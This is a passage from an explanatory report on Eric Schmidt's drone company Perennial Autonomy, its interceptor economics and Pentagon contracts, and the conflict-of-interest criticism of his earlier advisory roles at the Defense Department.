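Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told the Times that growing autonomy in drones raised serious questions about human rights and the protection of civilians. He called the capacity to select targets autonomously "a moral line that should not be crossed". The company's position is that it has not crossed that line. The source close to the company told Rozouvan that the Bumblebee was "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous" and that the company did not support fully autonomous selection or engagement of targets.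 Ukrainian soldiers gave the Times the same account. Schmidt said in 2024 that a weapon deciding on its own "would be terrible".

This is a good answer about the drones as pilots have described them, but Asaro was talking about a capacity, and most of it already exists. The software recognises targets, follows them and completes the attack. A person stays in the loop because of a design decision, which the company or a skilled programmer who copied the drone could reverse. There is also pressure to do so. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told the Times that his government was trying to encourage "every stage of autonomy", and Schmidt has pointed out that Russia and China have no doctrine of keeping a human in the loop.

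The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and review by senior officials, but it leaves much open to interpretation because it does not define "appropriate". Google's 2026 contract also relies heavily on that word. In *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, a spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, wrote that Perennial Autonomy's drone systems combine detection, tracking and "autonomous targeting" while troops keep the decision to use lethal force. He did not explain how troops make that decision or whether they can reverse it.

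### What a $15,000 interceptor saves

In April 2026, US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told lawmakers that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops early in the Iran war for roughly $15,000 each, or about $195 million in total. American forces needed them to counter Shahed drones, which Russia also uses. Driscoll described a war of attrition and put the price of a Shahed at $30,000 to $50,000, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech*.

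At those prices, the defender spends less than the attacker only if enough interceptors hit. The average cost of a kill is the price of one interceptor divided by the share that hit. If every Merops hits, a kill costs $15,000, half the price of the cheapest Shahed. If half miss, a kill takes an average of two interceptors and costs $30,000, the same as that Shahed. Against a $50,000 Shahed, the defender still spends less at three interceptors per kill ($45,000) but more at four ($60,000). These figures exclude the launchers, sensors and crews.

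The hit rate is therefore crucial, but there is little evidence on it. Fedorov told the Times that the Merops's hit rate was "as high as 95 percent"; at that rate, each kill would cost about $15,800. He showed videos of successful strikes, but "as high as" describes the best results rather than the average, and he represented a government that wanted more of the drones. A company spokesperson declined to say how the equipment had performed in the Middle East, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $500 million contract to Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone systems*.

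The company says the Merops intercepted more than 4,000 Russian drones in Ukraine between mid-2024 and May 2026, or about six a day, which is plausible for a country attacked almost every night. Fedorov's videos show that the interceptor works, Ukrainian officials told the Times it was more effective than their own early interceptors, and the Army's large purchase suggests that American officials were persuaded. But nobody outside the company has published a count that confirms the total, and the hit rate can't be calculated without the number of interceptors launched.

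Driscoll's comparison is also a little too demanding. An army deciding whether to fire a Merops has to consider what else it could fire and what the Shahed would destroy if it got through. DefenseScoop noted that the Iran war had exposed the imbalance of using expensive defenses against cheap drones. The Merops can be worth buying even if stopping a Shahed costs more than the Shahed itself. At four interceptors per kill, $60,000 could still be a bargain if the alternative is a far more expensive missile or a burning fuel depot.

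### The American contracts

The company's American business grew quickly in 2026, though its best-known contract is a poor guide to how much money it has received:

| Date in 2026 | Product | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Bumblebee V2, a newer model | $5.2 million | Bought for testing as an interceptor |
| Early in the Iran war | Merops | About 13,000, for roughly $195 million | Bought |
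| 18 May | Merops, Bumblebee and Hornet | Contract ceiling of $500 million | No orders by 8 July |
| Reported 1 October | Drones for long-range attack | 8,000 | Ordered |

The May contract lets the counter-drone task force order any of the three drones as it needs them. It ends after three years or when the Pentagon has paid out the maximum of $500 million, whichever comes first. Roaten (2026), in *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor*, reported that the task force had placed no orders under the contract by 8 July. At that point, the earlier Merops purchase was worth much more to the company, although it was less than half the $500 million that headlines treated as the value of the May award.

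The task force was still deciding about the Bumblebee, which had to pass trials despite its contract's high ceiling. It had evaluated the V2 for nine weeks in total, and soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment had just spent three weeks trying to knock down small drones with it. Lieutenant Colonel Alex Morse, an acquisition officer, said his team would next recommend whether to move the drone on to wider testing.

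American forces were using the Hornet in more exercises at the same time. Soldiers launched it in Lithuania and Poland in May, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army deploys combat-proven Hornet strike drone* (2026). The 2nd Marine Division trained with the company for several days over the summer, according to Singsit's *US Marines test Perennial Autonomy drones for recon and attack* (2026).

The autumn order came from a separate programme, Drone Dominance, a $1 billion Pentagon competition for cheap drones. Companies with higher scores receive larger orders. Perennial Autonomy came first in the "deep-strike" tests, where operators attacked from beyond the range of enemy defenses. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, reported that the Pentagon ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial Autonomy and 14,000 from Neros, another young Californian firm.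 The autumn order is better evidence of Perennial Autonomy's merit than the May contract, because the company had to beat rivals in a test to win it.

By mid-October the Merops was a program of record, meaning an established program with its own place in the Army's budget plans. This took the Army 142 days, according to *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026). The Merops is a good example of the faster buying Schmidt had called for in 2018, although the 142 days do not include its earlier use in Ukraine, where soldiers had been testing it in combat since mid-2024.

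## The conflict-of-interest criticism and the replies

The conflict-of-interest criticism mostly concerns Schmidt's years on the Defense Innovation Board and the NSCAI, from 2016 to 2021, before he started selling drones. In that period he advised the government to buy more AI, cloud computing and commercial software while he held billions of dollars in Alphabet shares and invested in start-ups that could sell these products. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote to the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, that Schmidt's investments and the lack of public disclosure made the advisory boards look like "yet another tool for influence-peddling and profiteering".

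Schmidt's holdings are well documented. That they shaped his advice is an inference, and his critics have much less evidence for it.

### What the law asks of an unpaid adviser

The Pentagon appoints its outside advisers as "special government employees", a status for people who work for the government temporarily, with or without pay. A 2004 guide for the officials who manage advisory committees, the DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Keeping Committees Clear of Ethical Problems*, sets out the procedure:

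1. The adviser reports their financial interests before starting work, and again each year if reappointed. The report may be confidential.
2. The adviser signs a statement promising to stay out of particular matters that may affect those interests.
3. The committee's manager compares the report with the agenda before each meeting.
4. If a conflict comes up, the adviser normally leaves the room, although the Pentagon can sometimes grant a waiver instead.

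A criminal law bars advisers, when acting in their official role, from taking a substantial part in a "particular matter" that they know will have a direct and predictable effect on their finances. Violations carry penalties of up to five years in prison. Advisers can break the law without meaning to profit, and the size of the gain doesn't matter.

The conflict-of-interest question depends almost entirely on what counts as a "particular matter." The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) limits the term to matters focused on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. The term covers a rule for meat-packing plants but not a safety rule for all employers. An adviser who owns technology shares can therefore lawfully tell the Pentagon to use more software, even if he profits from it.

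Advice can be a "particular matter" even if it doesn't name a company. The Pentagon's guide gives the example of a committee that recommends buying more drones. Only two or three companies made them at the time, so a member with a stake in one of those companies might have a conflict.

The same guide allows a waiver if the shares make up less than 5 percent of an adviser's portfolio. Schmidt's Alphabet shares were worth $5.3 billion, about 40 percent of his $13 billion fortune, according to The New York Times' *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (2020), so he could hardly have obtained one. He also remained on the company's payroll as an adviser, for $1 a year. He therefore had to stay out of any particular matter that affected Google.

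### Google's contracts and the board's advice on cloud computing

Google and the Pentagon agreed early on to keep Schmidt's two roles separate. Schmidt told Defense One in April 2018 that nobody was allowed to brief him on Google's or Alphabet's business with the Pentagon, and that his emails were screened. He said the rule also covered JEDI, the large cloud contract Google then wanted, and that he had first heard its name the day before, when someone mentioned it by accident.

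Critics point to a visit Schmidt made in 2016, as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, to the drone operations centre at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where dozens of people were watching video feeds. One of the visitors remarked that recognition software could do most of this work far more efficiently. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a joint investigation by ProPublica and Fortune, reported that a little over a year later Google won a $17 million subcontract on Maven to help automate that kind of work.

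This sequence shows that Schmidt knew things that would have been useful to Google, but not that he passed them on. He told The New York Times that he had encouraged the Pentagon to pursue Maven but had no part in its choice of Google. If he learned of Google's role from the press, as he said, he could not have promoted the company's contract before then. The separation rule does less to answer the worry about leaks, because it mainly restricted what people could tell him, not what he could tell Google.

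The rule also became much less useful once the press had named Google. Schmidt knew about the contract when he testified in April 2018 and urged the Pentagon to continue Maven's work. That advice came close to involving a particular matter, because Google was being paid for some of the work. But the law covers only official acts, and it is unclear whether he was testifying for the board or as a private citizen. Warren did not raise the testimony, though it is a stronger point against him than the visit to Creech.

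The board's advice on cloud computing poses a similar problem. In October 2016 it urged the Pentagon to fix its shortage of computing power and storage, and favoured a single cloud for the whole department. Google later prepared a bid for the JEDI contract, which could have been worth $10 billion over ten years. Few companies could build a cloud of that size, so the advice may have counted as a particular matter by the reasoning in the drone example, although the board recommended no supplier.

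The cloud advice is nevertheless poor evidence that Schmidt was serving Google. Government officials had observed that only Amazon could meet the contract's high security requirement, and Google eventually dropped out. An adviser who wanted to help Google would more likely have told the Pentagon to split the work among several suppliers.

### The ethics officer's objections

Roma Laster, a former Marine, was the Pentagon official responsible for the board members' compliance with ethics rules. At one briefing, Schmidt asked which cloud provider a data project used. When he heard it was Amazon, he asked whether the team had considered others. Laster recorded the question as a "point of concern" because Schmidt chaired the parent of a major cloud provider.

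The question alone proves little, because any competent engineer might have asked it. But it could sound like a hint because Alphabet's chairman asked it, and he could easily have left it to another board member.

Laster's account of later events is more serious. James Mattis, who became defense secretary in 2017, let board members travel anywhere in the department and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programmes. Laster asked how to apply the policy because she feared it would give some vendors an unfair advantage. Three board members worked directly or indirectly for Google. Bandler and colleagues reported that Schmidt had asked for this freedom. The Pentagon replied that he had "no more and no less" access than under Mattis's predecessor, and a former spokeswoman for Mattis said members needed full access to do their job.

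According to the grievance she later filed, which failed, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, and she was ordered to stand down and never speak to Schmidt again. Her boss allegedly told her that Schmidt was a billionaire who "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". She lost her role with the board in November 2017 but stayed at the Pentagon. A former official said she lost the role because she had insisted on the rules.

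Joshua Marcuse, the board's former executive director, was working at Google when he told The New York Times that Schmidt had been "scrupulous and diligent" about avoiding conflicts. Schmidt said he had followed the rules. One Silicon Valley supporter saw the dispute as bureaucrats using rules to slow progress. None of these replies addresses the alleged threat, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Laster's own complaint.

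If her account is right, her treatment matters much more than the question about Amazon. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office tells committee managers that it does not know what their committees discuss and relies on them to spot conflicts. A chairman who could silence the board's manager would therefore remove its main safeguard against conflicts.

### The Stanford petition and the lawsuit over secrecy

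In September 2019, a month after the ProPublica report, former Google researcher Jack Poulson organised an open letter asking Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence to withdraw Schmidt's invitation to speak at a conference on AI ethics. By late October it had about 50 signatories, including about a dozen engineers still at Google, according to VentureBeat's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns against overregulation of AI* (2019).

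The letter accused Schmidt of abetting censorship in China and of failing to hold a senior Google executive to account over sexual harassment (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford AI Conference draws criticism for inviting former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, 2019). These complaints concerned how he had run Google, so they add little to the case about his government work. Poulson had a broader and more relevant worry, that Stanford was using its standing as a non-profit to create a forum that technology executives controlled but the public would accept as neutral. He objected to Schmidt as a keynote speaker but would have accepted him as one member of a round table.

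John Etchemendy, the institute's co-director, said Poulson had given no concrete evidence of bias. Rob Reich, an associate director, invited Poulson to challenge Schmidt in person. The institute did not withdraw Schmidt's invitation, and he spoke on 28 October alongside Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who wanted stricter regulation. Schmidt was also helping to set ethical standards for the technology he wanted the Pentagon to buy, through the Defense Innovation Board, which was due to publish its recommendations on AI ethics three days after the event.

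The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued the NSCAI that September to make it open its meetings and release its records (*Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief*, 2019). John Davisson, an EPIC lawyer, complained that the public could not see what Schmidt had told the commission about his business interests.

EPIC won on the main points. In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Freedom of Information Act covered the commission, which had to release existing records on request. In June 2020, he ruled in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that it also had to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers. The commission then held public meetings and handed over thousands of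 pages. According to EPIC (2021), the two sides settled the remaining claim, over legal fees, in July 2021.

Both rulings concerned secrecy and did not address whether Schmidt had behaved properly. The New York Times found that most of the first few hundred pages did not involve him or his businesses. The lawsuit is good evidence that the commission was too closed and that outsiders could not check for conflicts while it worked, but it is not evidence that Schmidt had done anything they would have caught.

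### Rebellion Defense and the other start-ups

Schmidt left Alphabet's board in June 2019. A month later he invested in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that analysed drone video, much as Maven did, and was founded by former Pentagon employees. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, put in more money, and he joined the start-up's board. He was chairing the NSCAI at the time, and the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2020) still list him as a voting member in March 2020.

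The conflict law required Schmidt, as a director of Rebellion, to treat the company's financial interests as his own. Chris Lynch, Rebellion's chief executive, said Schmidt advised the company only on hiring and growth. Schmidt said he had not urged the Pentagon to buy Rebellion's products. Warren cited no conversation or document that contradicts either man. She did cite a report that the Air Force had selected Rebellion for up to $950 million in contracts, but the company may have earned much less than that ceiling.

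In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped write AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. Warren recounts that one of these investments was a personal stake in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He had disclosed the stake to the government, but the public learned only later that it overlapped with his advisory work. Warren also cited a report by the news site Protocol that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies.

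The fullest list of his investments comes from the Bull Moose Project, which the Sherbrooke Record describes as a group promoting "America First" policies. In *Eric Schmidt Inc*, it counts at least 57 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and Innovation Endeavors while he ran the commission. The group is hostile to him and sometimes careless. It claims that his conflicts were "never" disclosed, then adds that he filed a 38-page financial disclosure, compared with an average of five pages for a commissioner. Its examples are more useful than its conclusions:

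| Company | Business | Schmidt's link | Government link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Rockets | Innovation Endeavors | Picked by AFWERX, an Air Force innovation programme, in October 2020 |
| Duality Technologies | Encryption | Team8, an investment group | DARPA project, announced March 2021 |
| Covariant | Robotics | Investor in a fund that backed it | Praised in the NSCAI's final report |
| Lilt | Translation | Investor in a fund that backed it | $1.2 million in federal contracts |

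Astra is the closest match between Schmidt's advice and his holdings, because he had publicly promoted AFWERX, but support for a whole innovation programme probably counts as broad policy. Covariant and Lilt are weaker examples because Schmidt held them through funds that other people ran, and the conflict law applies only to interests an adviser knows about.

### Warren's letter

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Austin on 13 December 2022. She argued mainly that the NSCAI's recommendation to double federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 could send money to companies in which Schmidt had invested, which she called "a clear conflict of interest". Her office's press release, *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022), was more cautious, saying that his investments "may have created" a direct conflict.

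Warren was right that Schmidt had a conflict of interest in the everyday sense, because he stood to gain from his own advice. He also had real influence. Warren quoted his boast that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". Her legal case was weaker, because the Code of Federal Regulations lists broad health-care reform and extra money for prosecuting white-collar crime as examples of policies that are not particular matters, and a general increase in research spending looks much more like these than like a purchase of drones.

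The bill she promoted as a remedy fits this reading. It would make agencies publish advisers' ethics and recusal information, and would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal staff. Much of what she objected to, including the confidentiality of his disclosures, was therefore probably legal at the time.

Warren put ten questions to the Pentagon. She asked whether it had given Schmidt any waivers, whether it had known about Beacon and told him to sell the stake or stand aside, and whether it had referred any concerns about its advisory boards to ethics officials or the inspector general. She wanted answers by 17 January 2023, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon gave any. Her letter cites no finding by any authority that Schmidt broke the rules, and none that cleared him. The records she requested could settle the matter.

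### Whether his investments explain his advice

Schmidt told The New York Times that he owed the country a debt for his wealth. He said he had at first turned down the chairmanship of the Defense Innovation Board because he was busy and had no military background. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, persuaded him that the Pentagon needed his expertise. Schmidt then visited about 100 bases, which suggests that selling software was not his only motive.

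In 2016, Air Force officers in Qatar were scheduling refuelling flights on a whiteboard, which took them eight hours. Schmidt and Pentagon staff worked with the technology company Pivotal to give them software for the job, which is the kind of help Carter wanted from Schmidt. Most people who know how to build software at scale own part of a company that does it, so a ban on advisers with such holdings would exclude much of the talent the Pentagon lacked.

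The timing also favors Schmidt, at least on the start-ups. He was urging the Pentagon to adopt AI and cloud computing two or three years before he invested in Rebellion, so that investment cannot explain his original advice. He may have invested in things he already believed in. But he owned Alphabet shares throughout, so the timing does not answer the criticism about those.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry While Warning U.S* makes almost the opposite complaint, that he pursued business ties with China's AI industry while warning Americans about it. The report cites a $17 million investment by his foundation in 2019. This conduct may be hypocritical, but it fits poorly with the theory that he exaggerated the Chinese threat to enrich himself.

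Schmidt most likely believed his advice and also stood to profit from it. His sincerity is not a full defense, because an adviser's holdings can bias him without his noticing. Publishing Schmidt's holdings and recusals would have let others judge whether his advice was biased, while barely reducing the Pentagon's access to his knowledge.

### The later drone sales

Schmidt founded his drone company, Perennial Autonomy, in 2023, after he had left the Defense Innovation Board. If he had owned it while he sat on the board, the guide's example about drone purchases would have described his position almost exactly. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, nominated him to another federal commission in 2022, but its subject was biotechnology. He sells drones as a businessman, so the law on official acts does not apply.

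The sales raise a separate question of how much he gained from his years advising the Pentagon. He toured bases, sat in meetings that most of his competitors could not attend, and met many of the officials who decide what the military needs. This advantage is hard to measure and would be hard to ban without discouraging people from serving. Open tests, such as the deep-strike trials his company won in 2026, are a good safeguard because a company with a better drone can win even if its competitors have better connections.

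Schmidt still gives policy advice through his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which EPIC calls a "privatized version of the AI Commission". The openness rules that EPIC enforced in court apply to federal advisory bodies, not to private think tanks. If the project recommended that the Pentagon buy more drones, the rules for government advisers would not require Schmidt to disclose his stake or recuse himself.
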